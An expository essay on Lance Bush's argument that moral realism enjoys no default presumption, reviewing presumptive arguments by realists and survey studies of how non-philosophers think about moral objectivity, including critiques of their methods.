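# Lance Bush's argument that moral realism deserves no default presumption

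## The presumption in favour of moral realism and what Bush denies

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Much of it concerns moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth is stance-independent, meaning that nobody's thoughts or feelings make them true. Many realists believe their view starts with an advantage. They say that ordinary people already treat morality as objective, so antirealists have to argue against realism, while realists need only answer those arguments.

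Lance Bush, an instructor at Virginia Tech with a doctorate in psychology and a master's degree in philosophy, studies how people without philosophical training think about the nature of morality. He denies that anyone has shown that these people are moral realists. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is one of his regular opponents and defends realism largely by appealing to how moral claims seem on reflection.

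### Realism and three ways to deny it

*Morality is Objective*, a post by Bentham's Bulldog on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains stance-independence with examples. Whether a man has arms doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. Ice cream, by contrast, is tasty to some people and not to others, and those who dislike it are not making an error. Suppose someone hits a baby with a hammer. A realist holds that the act is wrong even if the attacker, an onlooker or a whole society approves of it. Stance-independence excludes only dependence on what people think of the act. The wrongness may still depend on minds in another way, since the baby's suffering is presumably a large part of what makes the act wrong.

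A moral realist thinks that stealing is wrong and would remain wrong even if everybody came to approve of it. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, divides those who disagree into three groups. Noncognitivists think that people who say "stealing is wrong" are not asserting anything. On A. J. Ayer's version, saying that stealing money is wrong is roughly like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that people are asserting something, but that it is untrue because nothing has the property of moral wrongness, much as atheists think that "God loves you" is untrue because there is no God. Non-objectivists agree that stealing is wrong but think that somebody's attitudes make it so. Joyce illustrates this kind of dependence with a diamond, which would be worth more than $1,000 if we all thought it was, although we could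 all be mistaken about whether it consists of carbon.

Relativists, who think that moral claims are true only relative to a person or a culture, usually belong in this last camp, but not always. Someone who believed that different castes have different duties, and that the universe simply is that way, would be both a relativist and a realist.

### The presumptive argument

The argument that gives realism its head start has two premises.

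1. Ordinary people experience morality, or speak of it, as stance-independent.
2. This gives us a prima facie reason to accept realism (a reason that stands until something defeats it), or at least puts the burden of proof on realism's opponents.

According to Sinclair (2012), in *The Pretensions of Moral Realism*, most realists use some argument of this kind, and often several together. They differ over which part of ordinary moral life is meant to support the first premise.

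Some philosophers base the presumption on moral experience. Jonathan Dancy wrote in 1986 that we experience value as part of the fabric of the world, and that we should take it to be so unless we find reasons not to. He thought this was the main argument for realism and perhaps the only one. David McNaughton also started from moral experience in 1988, and added that people who make moral judgements assume that the correctness of those judgements does not depend on facts about themselves or their community. He concluded that a realist "has only to rebut the arguments" against realism, but accepted that such a presumption can be defeated.

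Others appeal to moral language. In 2003, Russ Shafer-Landau stressed that people put "it is true that" in front of moral sentences. "Stealing is wrong" also works grammatically just as "the cat is brown" does. It can follow "if", it can become a question, and someone can believe it. Cheers and commands behave differently, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, since nobody can sensibly ask "go Dodgers?" This is good evidence against noncognitivism, but not against error theory or relativism, which also take moral sentences to be statements. An argument from grammar to realism needs the further claim that people take these statements to be true independently of anyone's stance, which the grammar does not show.

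A third version appeals to common sense. David Brink wrote in 1989, "We begin as (tacit) cognitivists and realists about ethics." He argued that we should give up realism only if it commits us to something unacceptable about the world or our knowledge of it. Bentham's Bulldog goes further in the post *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* and likens the moral antirealist to a sceptic who doubts that the external world exists. On this view, people who argue over abortion or eating meat already assume that there is a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Stance-independence is at least part of the claim here, so the claim attributes a fairly specific philosophical assumption to millions of people who have never discussed it.

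### What Bush argues

Bush set out his reply in a comment under *Morality is Objective*, after the philosopher Richard Chappell had asked why it should matter what most people think. Together with a YouTube comment of his that a blog post on descriptive metaethics, *Part I* (2025), reproduces, it comes to this:

1. Realists often claim a presumption in their favour on the ground that ordinary moral thought, speech and experience are realist.
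2. Whether they are is a question about human psychology. Answering it takes research on non-philosophers, and a philosopher's impression of what people think is no substitute.
3. The research does not show that most people are realists, and the everyday habits that philosophers point to are compatible with antirealism.
4. So nobody has established that ordinary people are realists.
5. A presumption that rests on their being realists therefore has no support.

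Only part of step 3 depends on surveys, which in Bush's reading often find high rates of antirealist answers. In the YouTube exchange, a commenter named Nathan listed four habits he took to be signs of realism: people think they have been wrong about moral questions, that societies can progress or decline morally, that a group's disapproval of an act does not suffice to make it wrong, and that one side in a moral dispute can be mistaken. Bush answers that none of these habits would be good evidence of realism even if surveys confirmed them.

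Bush's reply about progress is convincing. People speak of getting better as artists, or of progress towards goals they chose for themselves, without supposing that the standard exists independently of them. He is also right about disapproval. Agent relativists judge an act by the standards of the person who performs it or of that person's group. Appraiser relativists judge it by the standards of whoever is doing the judging, so they can condemn a practice that an entire foreign society approves. Bush, who is an antirealist, himself says that a society's approval does not make slavery right. A person who says this has rejected agent relativism at most.

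Bush's argument is weaker on moral mistakes. He suggests that a relativist who steals in violation of her own standards has made a moral mistake of a sort, but he concedes that this differs from having been wrong about whether stealing is wrong, which is the kind of mistake Nathan had in mind. Antirealists can account for some of these cases, such as when a woman discovers that she had misjudged what her own deeper values imply. It is harder for them to account for someone who thinks that even her deepest values, after full reflection, might be in error. Bush answers that no solid body of cross-cultural evidence shows that ordinary people think this about themselves. If they did, that would give the presumption some support.

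If Bush's argument works, realism loses one of its supports, but nothing follows about whether realism is true. Bush wrote, "I don't think moral realism relies on presumptive arguments," and claimed only that such arguments are fairly common. The loss would matter more to Dancy than to most realists, because he suspects there might be no other argument for realism. Bush rejects realism on separate grounds, because he thinks every version of it is trivial, false or unintelligible.

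Bush's argument does not require ordinary people to be antirealists. It would work equally well if most of them held no definite position, the hypothesis he develops in his doctoral dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories* (2023).

### Whether a realist public would be evidence

Even if the surveys had found that nearly everyone is a realist, the second premise would still need a defence, which no survey can provide.

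Don Loeb pressed this point in 2007. He doubted that moral experience is as uniformly realist as philosophers had claimed, but granted the claim for the sake of argument and asked how such experience could be evidence for realism. The obvious answer is that we experience morality as a realm of fact because it is one. Yet whether moral facts explain anything is among the main points in dispute between the two sides. Realists cannot base a presumption on that point until they have established it, and by then they would no longer need the presumption. Loeb also denied that a belief gains credit merely because people have it. Someone who feels sure that the next lottery number will be even should still put the odds at one in two, even if most people share the feeling. He concluded that, at a minimum, the two sides should start on an even footing.

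Sinclair reaches a similar verdict by different reasoning. He finds three steps in the argument: moral practice appears to have certain features, only realism can vindicate those features, and they need vindicating. To vindicate a feature, in his sense, is to justify continuing a practice that has it. Loeb had objected to the third step. If metaethics is to leave open the possibility that ordinary morality is deeply mistaken, as error theorists believe, we cannot require every metaethical theory to preserve ordinary assumptions. Sinclair thinks this objection goes too far. We could stop talking about witches and lose little, but moral talk makes possible a kind of practical reflection and discussion that we have good reason to keep. He therefore counts it against a theory if it cannot accommodate the important features of moral talk.

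Sinclair argues that the usual features of moral practice never created a presumption in favour of realism, so antirealists have nothing to outweigh. Realists either describe these features in terms that are already realist, in which case it is doubtful that ordinary practice has them, or they underestimate how well antirealists can vindicate the features it does have. Some realists retreat to the weaker claim that realism vindicates the practice more *naturally*, but Sinclair finds no sense of "naturally" that makes this claim work. He leaves open that some feature nobody has yet proposed might create a presumption. His first complaint, about realist descriptions of the practice, is close to Bush's, but Bush also insists that we need data to settle what ordinary practice contains.

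Joyce addresses majority opinion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Is either moral realism or moral anti-realism more intuitive than the other?* Most people think that a rock dropped from the mast of a moving ship will land behind the mast, but no physicist counts this against the theory that it will not. Atheists are a minority in every modern nation, but they do not usually treat this as evidence against atheism. Religion is the closer comparison to metaethics, since anyone can drop a rock and see where it lands, and metaethics has no such test. Whichever religious view is correct, if any is, an enormous number of people are wrong about something fundamental, which makes it hard to treat popularity as a guide to truth on questions of this kind.

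Joyce also asks how long a presumption would last if there were one. Perhaps a widespread intuition earns a view some credit before anyone examines the arguments. But once an antirealist has explained, with some empirical support, why people would believe in objective morality even if it did not exist, the realist cannot cite the same intuition as a new objection. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, held that people project their emotions and preferences onto the world and then seem to find moral properties there, so anyone who accepts his theory should expect it to feel wrong. A realist can dispute the explanation, but the debate is then about the explanation and no longer about which side has common sense in its favour.

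More recently, in *The Irrationality of Folk Metaethics*, Colebrook (2021) reviews evidence that people without a philosophical education have a mixture of realist and antirealist attitudes, and argues that the typical causes of these attitudes are insensitive to whether the attitudes are true. Colebrook concludes that the attitudes are irrational unless something else justifies them, and that neither side should use them as evidence. Antirealists therefore could not argue that relativism is true because the public is relativist. Bush can accept this, since he needs the survey answers only to rebut a claim about what people think. The argument also leaves some room for realists who trust their own judgement after study, because Colebrook's claim about causes concerns only people without a philosophical education.

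Some realists start from this presumption. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Dogramaci (2021) offers no positive argument for realism and maintains that none is necessary, because the view is "obvious at the outset". On this view, we all know that torturing a pig just for pleasure is wrong for everyone, whatever any of us says, thinks or wants, and only an extraordinarily powerful case could overturn something so plausible.

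The rest of the paper defends realism, much as McNaughton recommended, against arguments from moral disagreement. Sharon Street has argued that evolution could have given us any of a vast number of sets of moral beliefs, so if realism were true, our having the correct set would be like winning a lottery. Dogramaci replies that the comparison works only if our imagined counterparts, such as those who praise infanticide, really disagree with us, and hence share our moral concepts. They may not share them. On one influential theory of how thoughts get their content, the right interpretation of a creature is, within limits, the one that makes as many of its beliefs true as possible. Our counterparts would then probably have different concepts from ours, and our own concepts would fit the things we apply them to, so our having correct moral beliefs would not depend on the kind of luck Street describes.

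Dogramaci knows that many people surveyed see no real disagreement between rival moral communities, and asks, "why should I trust other people on this?" The question is about disagreement rather than realism as such, but a realist could ask the same thing about realism, and Bush's argument does not work against someone who does. If I am a realist because realism is obvious to me, I have made no claim about the public that a survey could refute. But "We all know it" is a claim about the public, and Dogramaci would have to drop it or defend it.

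Dogramaci counts expressivism as compatible with this "minimal" realism. Expressivists, the successors of Ayer, take moral judgements to express attitudes. They can sincerely say that torturing the pig would be wrong whatever anyone thought, because they are expressing opposition to the torture whatever anyone thinks. The obviousness of the example may therefore be evidence against relativism and error theory while leaving open whether there are moral facts of the kind that Dancy and McNaughton believed in. A realist who also wants to accept those facts without argument has to rely on the claim that they seem to exist, and on a principle that such seemings are reasons for belief.

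## What studies of non-philosophers have found

Psychologists can study how morality seems to people without philosophical training, but they can't learn much by asking them whether morality is objective. Goodwin and Darley (2008) pointed out in *The psychology of meta-ethics* that people could interpret that question in many ways, and the researcher would not know which. Researchers in folk metaethics, the study of what ordinary people think about the nature of moral truth, therefore ask narrower questions and infer a position from the answers. Most have used one or both of the questions that Goodwin and Darley asked Princeton students.

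### The two standard questions

In the first experiment, 50 undergraduates read 26 statements. Some were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles) and some were moral (it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday). Others concerned social convention (it is wrong to wear pajamas to a seminar) or taste (Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown). The students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and said whether it was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". Philosophers call a statement truth-apt if it can be true or false, so this last question is a measure of truth-aptness.

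The experimenter then picked five statements on which the student had a strong view, two of them moral, and told the student that an earlier participant sharply disagreed. In this disagreement measure, the student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken, or could give another answer. If a question has a single correct answer, two people who contradict each other about it cannot both be right.

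Psychologists usually use "objectivism" to mean treating a moral claim as having one correct answer. Goodwin and Darley measured it by combining students' answers to two questions into a three-point scale. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true or false and also said that at least one of two people who disagreed about it was mistaken. They scored 1 if they called it an opinion and said that neither person need be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. Factual statements averaged 2.91, moral statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34.

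In the second experiment, 71 undergraduates and five seminary students answered a different truth-aptness question. They said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement's truth. Goodwin and Darley changed the question because some students might have used "true" merely to express confidence. This time moral statements averaged 2.60 and factual ones 2.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The factual statement was usually that humans evolved from earlier primates, and students were slightly less objectivist about that than about the location of Boston.

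The third experiment was a web survey of 247 Princeton students, who read about a man giving a tenth of his income to charity, a woman inventing an alibi for a friend accused of murder, and a woman having an abortion because she could not afford a child. Students who based their morality on God tended to be more objectivist about all three cases, though only marginally so about charity. Political views made no difference. Students' objectivism about one case poorly predicted their objectivism about the others, which is evidence against the idea that each student applied a general view of moral truth to all three.

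### Reading the average and reading the spread

The averages seem to support the realists' presumption, but they come from very few moral statements. Goodwin and Darley wrote that many participants arguably saw their ethical beliefs as true independently of anyone's mind. In the first experiment, 84% of the students considered a disagreement about cheating on a lifeguard exam and 60% one about bank robbery, but only 2% considered one about assisted dying and none considered one about abortion. In the second, the only moral statements at this stage concerned cheating, robbery and racial discrimination. The score of 2.60 therefore describes how students treat wrongs that almost everyone condemns.

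Their answers to the truth-aptness questions cover a wider range. On bank robbery, 61% of students in the first experiment called the statement true, and 83% in the second said that there could be a correct answer. For the claim that it is good to give anonymously to charity, the figures were 36% and 51%. For the claim that early abortion is permissible, only 8% chose "true" or "false", and 22% said that there could be a correct answer. Strength of conviction does not fully explain these gaps. In the second experiment, students agreed slightly more strongly with the charity claim than with the robbery claim, but were much less likely to think the charity claim had a correct answer.

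Realists can therefore cite how similarly the students treated moral and factual statements, while critics can cite how differently they treated robbery and abortion. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 in the second, gave the same kind of answer to all eight moral statements. Researchers use the term metaethical pluralism for this pattern, in which people treat some moral issues as a realist would and others as an antirealist would.

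Goodwin and Darley's finding that responses varied between moral statements is sounder than their average. Theriault and Young (2018) object that researchers cannot draw statistical conclusions about morality in general by averaging over a few statements they chose themselves. They add that in their own work people treated morals more like preferences than like facts. If Goodwin and Darley had asked about disagreements over abortion and stem cell research, their average would probably have been much lower. But a handful of statements is enough to show that people don't treat all moral claims alike.

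Other researchers have repeatedly found the same variation. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) describes one study in which participants decided for themselves which statements were moral. Even among the statements that most of them classed as moral, objectivity ratings ranged from 5% to 85%. So the variation does not arise simply because people regard abortion as something other than a moral question.

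The two measures are also only weakly correlated. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo gave versions of both to 384 American adults, asking about slavery, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage. The correlation was 0.27, so answers to one question account for about 7% of the variation in answers to the other. This makes it doubtful that adding them together, as Goodwin and Darley did, measures a single belief. Almost all participants agreed that the end of slavery was good, but when they rated a claim about slavery's wrongness on a scale from 1 (true or false) to 7 (an opinion), their average was 3.71, close to the middle.

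### What the early questions left out

In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) argues that Goodwin and Darley's study and three other early ones never supported realism, mainly because antirealists could comfortably give many of the answers that the researchers counted as realist.

A relativist can call "robbery is wrong" true, so a student who does so has ruled out noncognitivism but not relativism. Students chose "opinion" for 62% of the moral statements in Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, and denied that there could be a correct answer for 47% in the second. Pölzler classes all these answers as noncognitivist. That classification may be too specific, since a relativist could also call a moral claim an opinion, but the answers are not realist on either reading.

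The disagreement measure has a similar problem. The other person in Goodwin and Darley's study was another participant, presumably from the same university. Someone who thinks the majority view in a culture settles what is right will say, just as a realist will, that when two people in that culture disagree, one of them must be wrong. The same problem affects a study by Wainryb and colleagues, in which nearly all children aged five to nine said only one of two children who disagreed about whether hitting is okay could be right. The accompanying drawings showed the two who disagreed face to face.

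Shaun Nichols avoided this problem in 2004 by describing a disagreement between members of different cultures. In his five experiments, between 22% and 43% of participants chose the relativist answer. Pölzler stresses that realism did not get strong majorities, even though Nichols offered only one kind of antirealism and left out participants who were relativists about ordinary physical facts. Still, the realist answer was the most common in every experiment, reaching 78% in one, so these figures are better for realism than Pölzler allows. They show that people differ from one another, but not that the same person's view varies from issue to issue.

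In the fourth study, Nichols and Folds-Bennett asked children aged four to six whether grapes are yummy "for real" or only for some people, and asked similar questions about one monkey helping another. Pölzler thinks the results are unusable because a child could take "for some people" to be about who likes grapes rather than what makes them yummy.

His case for pluralism therefore rests mostly on Goodwin and Darley's data and on later work. For example, Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues found that 34 of 47 participants varied between issues in one experiment and all 63 did in another.

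A realist might reply that pluralists are realists. If realism requires only that *some* moral claims are true independently of anyone's stance, a person who thinks this about robbery but not about abortion accepts it. Pölzler answers that, on traditional metaethical theories, all moral sentences have the same kind of meaning, so a person who thinks that only some of them describe objective facts is neither a realist nor an antirealist. Realists who reject this demanding standard could still claim public support on robbery, but on these figures they could not on abortion, and the public is divided on charity.

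### Giving people more positions to choose from

Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to correct these faults in a new survey, reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. They list ten problems with earlier work. Besides leaving out varieties of antirealism, researchers had confused realism with the view that moral rules apply to everyone, decided for participants which statements were moral, and asked questions that people might answer by reporting their moral views or their confidence in them. Nobody had shown that participants understood "true" as philosophers do, or that they had any definite view about moral objectivity.

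Pölzler and Wright recruited 98 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 74 students at the College of Charleston in South Carolina. The survey took 45 minutes on average. The researchers excluded 55 people for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing, or copying explanations from Wikipedia, which left 117.

Participants first read about the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, and were told to set their own moral judgements aside. Nearly all (97%) could then state the difference, but only 69% of the online workers and 35% of the students used it to sort all 14 example sentences correctly at the first attempt. Those who made mistakes reread the explanation and tried again.

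Four tasks then asked about morality in general:

- The theory task described six positions. Moral facts might be independent of what anybody thinks (secular realism), or depend on God's will (theist realism), on the majority in a culture (cultural relativism) or on the individual (individual subjectivism). The other two options were error theory and noncognitivism.
- The comparison task asked whether morality is most like science or mathematics, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition, or exclamations such as "Yeah!"
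- The metaphor task asked whether moral facts are discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions.
- The disagreement task described two people from one culture who judge the same situation differently. Participants could say that one was right, both were right, both were wrong, or neither was right or wrong. Those who said that one was right next considered people from different cultures, each agreeing with the local majority. Anyone who now said that both were right counted as a cultural relativist.

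A separate truth-aptness question served only to distinguish noncognitivists from everyone else. Participants also answered the disagreement and truth-aptness questions about specific claims, drawn from a set of ten on subjects such as abortion, adultery and the death penalty. Each participant was asked only about those they had classed as moral. The table gives the percentage of answers for each position.

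| Position | Theory | Comparison | Metaphor | Disagreement | Average, general tasks | Disagreement, specific claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular realism | 20 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Theist realism | 12 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Cultural relativism | 27 | 46 | 53 | 19 | 36 | 24 |
| Individual subjectivism | 7 | 28 | 19 | 47 | 25 | 42 |
| Error theory | 4 | 3 | 4 (includes noncognitivism) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
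| Noncognitivism | 30 | 3 | – | 23 | 19 | 20 |

The published figures for the disagreement tasks add up to more than 100%, so small differences between positions mean little. Still, antirealist answers were clearly more common, making up 77% of the total on the general tasks and 89% on the specific claims. This is despite Pölzler and Wright counting people who think morality depends on God's will as realists, which some philosophers would dispute.

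No participant was consistently realist. Half of them, 59 people, gave antirealist answers on all the general tasks and on at least 90% of the specific ones. But few kept to a single antirealist theory. Only 11 people chose the same antirealist position on all four general tasks, and only 14 did so on at least 90% of the specific claims. Pölzler and Wright call this pattern anti-realist pluralism, in which people deny that there are objective moral truths about most or all issues but think moral truth depends partly on their own beliefs and partly on their culture's. One participant traced morality to "a person's personal opinion and the culture they grew up in". The survey could not show whether such people think that some issues are personal and others cultural, or that both influences apply to every issue.

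Scoring accounts for much of the contrast with earlier studies. Pölzler and Wright rescored the disagreement tasks in the old way, counting as a realist everyone who said that one of two disagreeing people from the same culture was right. Realist answers rose from 13% to 35% on the general task and from 11% to 40% on the specific claims, but were still a minority. Pölzler and Wright suggest other reasons for the contrast. They had not asked about extreme acts such as murder or rape, which might have drawn more realist answers. Excluding careless participants may have left them with an unusual sample, and their long explanations may have changed how people thought. They also warn that people outside Western cultures may think differently.

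Another limit, which Pölzler and Wright acknowledge, is that most tasks offered more antirealist options than realist ones. Someone who picked at random on the theory task would give an antirealist answer 67% of the time, and participants did so 68% of the time. On the disagreement tasks, random choices would produce antirealist answers more than three times in four. The totals alone are therefore weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that many individuals were consistently antirealist, which Pölzler and Wright calculate is unlikely to happen by chance, and that participants' written explanations mostly fitted their answers. In a separate study, the disagreement questions produced mainly realist answers about science and mainly antirealist ones about conventions and preferences, so people do choose the realist option when they think it fits.

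The results for particular issues are harder to explain. Realist answers made up 28% of responses to the claim that men who violently punish their children are cruel and 25% for a claim about overpriced drugs, but only 2% for racial discrimination in hiring and 0% for adultery. Most of Goodwin and Darley's students had thought there could be a correct answer about discrimination. Pölzler and Wright's sentences on discrimination and adultery defended the acts, calling one "not wrong" and the other "permissible", which may have affected the answers.

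Bush uses this survey against the realist presumption, although he doubts that participants understand such questions the way researchers intend. Pölzler and Wright think their findings would favour a presumption for *antirealism*, if people's intuitions can support a presumption at all. They recognise that realists may care about what people assume before they reflect, but that their survey, which included lessons and exercises, measured something closer to considered opinion.

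### Evidence that people are more objectivist

Sackris and Beebe (2016), in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan*, report two studies in which participants considered moral statements almost as objective as statements of physical fact and significantly more objective than statements of taste. Younger participants were less objectivist than older ones. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, describes the pattern as a gradual rise in objectivism over life, interrupted by a turn towards relativism in people's early twenties. If that is right, studies of students underestimate how objectivist the public is. All of Goodwin and Darley's participants were students, and so were 50 of the 117 people in Pölzler and Wright's final sample. But other research on age conflicts with this pattern, and Pölzler and Wright include Sackris and Beebe's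 work among the studies that failed to separate realists from cultural relativists.

Heiphetz and Young (2016) cite several studies in which younger children were more likely than older ones to say that only one person in a disagreement could be right. But according to Hopster, children begin at an early age to think that moral questions have one right answer when people widely agree on them, and not when they are controversial.

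Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) challenge the relativist findings more directly in *Folk moral objectivism*. They were answering a 2011 study in which Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people give more relativist answers when a classmate disagrees with someone from a remote warrior society, or with an alien, than when two people from the same culture disagree. Sousa and colleagues propose that people are objectivists about harmful acts they see as unjust, and think only the person who condemns such an act is right. Their results suggest that participants assume people from distant cultures haven't fully understood the act. Participants who say both sides are right may therefore think the two sides are judging different things, which is not evidence of relativism.

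This could also be true of some of the cultural relativists in Pölzler and Wright's survey, although the general version of their disagreement task specified that both people were judging the exact same situation. But even if all those cultural relativists were really realists, realist answers would remain a minority, at the rescored figures of 35% and 40%. The proposal also covers only harmful and unjust acts, so it is compatible with pluralism. People could be objectivists about robbery but not about stem cell research.

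There is less evidence from outside the United States. In *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues found that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants showed very similar patterns in how they attributed objectivity to moral statements. This is some reason to expect similar patterns in other, quite different societies. It does not show that the antirealist majority Pölzler and Wright found would appear there too, since Pölzler and Wright's survey, with its longer list of positions, came later.

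More recent work tries to explain the variation. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, including Bush, 2025) treats pluralism as well established and observes that recent studies have tended to find more relativist answers than objectivist ones. It proposes that people use such answers to signal whether they will tolerate disagreement. In its experiments, participants judged a person who gave a relativist answer to be more tolerant, more empathetic and a better companion than one who gave an objectivist answer, but less serious about morality. Participants' own answers also shifted when they tried to please someone who agreed or disagreed with them on a moral issue. Telling participants only that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is not yet clear how often people adjust their answers unprompted.

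If respondents' answers often express something other than a view about moral realism, the surveys are weaker evidence for both sides. A student who says that neither of two people who disagree about abortion need be mistaken may only be avoiding an argument. One who says that a defender of bank robbery is surely mistaken may be expressing her strong disapproval of robbery.

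## Bush's doubts about the surveys and the claim that most people have no settled view

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), Bush and David Moss argue that most participants in these surveys do not read the questions as questions about metaethics, or at least not in the way the researchers intend. Pölzler and other critics had concentrated on faults that researchers could correct, such as leaving out some kinds of antirealism. Bush and Moss think participants would still misunderstand the questions after those corrections. In their view, it is very hard to write any question that untrained people will take to be about what makes moral claims true.

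Bush and Moss, who have taught metaethics, say that students often fail to grasp the main distinctions even after weeks of classes. Survey participants usually get a paragraph of explanation or less. They are used to concrete moral questions, such as whether Alex was wrong to make a rude remark at a work party. If a question about moral truth resembles a more ordinary question, Bush and Moss expect people to answer the ordinary one.

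People who say that morality depends on the culture may mean different things. Suppose a gesture is insulting in one country and harmless in another. A realist who thinks needless insults are wrong everywhere will say the gesture is wrong in the first country and fine in the second. A relativist says that a culture's standards also decide whether needless insults are wrong at all. One questionnaire includes the statement "What is moral varies on the basis of context and society." Someone who agrees with it may mean either of these things, or only that societies have different moral beliefs.

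### What participants say they had in mind

Goodwin and Darley asked their participants why they thought the other person disagreed with them. They excluded 7 of 102 explanations because the participant had not taken the disagreement at face value. Bush and Moss reviewed 100 of the same explanations and counted an explanation as correct if it attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as in "the other person may have different values than I do." Only 41% met this standard. Another 44% showed an unintended reading, and 15% were unclear. Many participants imagined that the other person was thinking of a special case. One supposed that anybody who defended robbing a bank must have "extreme circumstances" in mind. Another, who read about someone firing a gun into a crowd, suggested that the shooter might be protecting people from a threat.

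These percentages come from Bush's own coding, and the gap between 7% and 44% suggests that the results depend heavily on the coder. A participant's guess about why somebody disagrees also doesn't establish how the participant understood the answer choices. Still, if a student believes that she and the other person are judging different robberies, her answer doesn't show whether she thinks two people could both be right about the same one.

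Non-moral questions provide better evidence. Beebe asked people to imagine a disagreement about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. In the United States, 45% said that both sides could be correct. A later study by Beebe and colleagues found similar figures in China (53%), Poland (48%) and Ecuador (53%). The American figure was 44% for the claim that the number of stars in the universe is even, but only 8% for the claim that New York is further north than Los Angeles. It is hard to believe that about half the people in four countries are relativists about whether Caesar drank wine on a particular day.

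Bush and Moss have a simpler explanation. "It is possible for both of you to be correct" can mean that either person might turn out to be right, or that both might be right at once. People who don't know what Caesar drank can sensibly agree with it in the first sense. Some children in the study by Wainryb and colleagues said that two people could both be right about an unclear factual matter, such as why a dog hadn't eaten its food. When asked why, 28% of the five-year-olds, 41% of the seven-year-olds and 66% of the nine-year-olds also appealed to uncertainty.

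Uncertainty might also explain why people give more objectivist answers about murder than about euthanasia. Ayars and Nichols had proposed that people treat wide agreement as evidence that a question has an objective answer. Bush and Moss suggest instead that people are surer about murder. Their proposal also accounts for the answers about Caesar, though not for every odd result. Three-quarters of Americans said that both sides could be correct about whether exercise helps people lose weight, perhaps because it helps some people and not others.

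Instead of asking about disagreement, researchers could ask directly whether a moral question has an objectively true answer, as Fisher and colleagues did. But then participants have to know what "objectively" means. Bush and Moss asked 57 American online workers to explain in their own words what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After comparing their assessments, Bush thought that three had described something independent of people's minds, and Moss thought that none had. Twenty-three participants (40%) described something closer to the opposite. One thought that morality was objective because people disagree about what is moral. Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is a legitimate meaning of the word.

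Bush and Moss judged the answers strictly. They doubted whether even "it means it's a fact, not an opinion" was correct, arguing that relativists believe in moral facts too. People can also use a word competently without being able to define it, but that does not explain the 40% who got the meaning backwards.

### Four reasons for the same answer

Suppose a woman tells researchers that abortion is wrong. They ask her whether, if someone disagrees, both of them could be correct or one of them must be mistaken. This is the wording that Beebe and Sackris used. She answers that both could be correct. She might have any of these thoughts:

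- Abortion is wrong by her standards and permissible by the other person's, and there is no further question about who is right.
- The answer depends on what a fetus can feel, which she doesn't know. One of them must be wrong, but it could be either.
- People should make up their own minds about abortion, and she doesn't like telling others that they are mistaken.
- She has healthy pregnancies in mind and assumes that the other person is thinking of pregnancies that endanger the woman's life. They may both be right about the cases they are considering.

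Only the first thought is relativist. A realist could have any of the other three, but the researchers would score someone with any of the four as a relativist.

The opposite answer, that one of the two people must be mistaken, is ambiguous too, because a cultural relativist can give it. Beebe (2021) points out in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* that if two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is certainly mistaken, even though only a convention makes it so.

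### Beebe's alternative

Beebe, who had used this question in several studies, agrees that it does not measure belief in objective moral truth. He thinks it measures whether people believe that two conflicting moral judgements can both be true, and that relativism best explains the results. According to indexical relativism, what a speaker claims by calling something wrong depends on the moral standards in force where she says it. "Wrong" is in this way similar to "I", which refers to the speaker, so that "I am an epistemologist" is true when Beebe says it and false when most other people do. If one person calls stealing wrong and another denies it, they contradict each other if they share the same moral standards, but may not if they come from very different cultures.

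This fits the finding by Sarkissian and colleagues that participants are more likely to say that both sides are right when one of them comes from a remote warrior society. They did so even about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Few participants can have been unsure whether that is wrong, so uncertainty is a poor explanation. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe repeated the experiment and also asked whether the two people really disagreed. Participants were just as likely to say yes when the two came from different cultures as when they shared one. This suggests that participants did not think the warrior was judging a different act, since more of them should then have said no.

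Beebe calls his question "a straightforward measure" of whether people think both judgements can be true. But the same wording produced the results about Caesar, and "Caesar drank wine" contains no word whose meaning shifts with the speaker's moral standards. Bush and Moss's explanation, that people misread the question, fits those answers better. Such misreading is evidently common, but it can't easily explain the effect of culture on its own. If Beebe is right about that effect, ordinary moral talk is relativist, which doesn't support realism.

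### Indeterminacy

Bush also hypothesizes metaethical indeterminacy, the view that most ordinary people hold no definite position, realist or antirealist. His doubts about the surveys don't imply this, because a convinced realist can misread a confusing question as easily as anyone else. Indeterminacy is the thesis of his Cornell dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories: The Indeterminacy of Folk Metaethics*. The title presumably alludes to Schrödinger's cat, which on one reading of quantum mechanics is neither alive nor dead until somebody looks.

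The idea is older than the dissertation. In his CV, Bush (2024) lists a 2016 talk with Moss on variability, inconsistency and indeterminacy in metaethics. He credits the philosopher Michael Gill, who argued in *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics* (2009) that mid-twentieth-century philosophers had assumed, without good reason, that ordinary moral talk was uniform and determinate enough to prove one side right.

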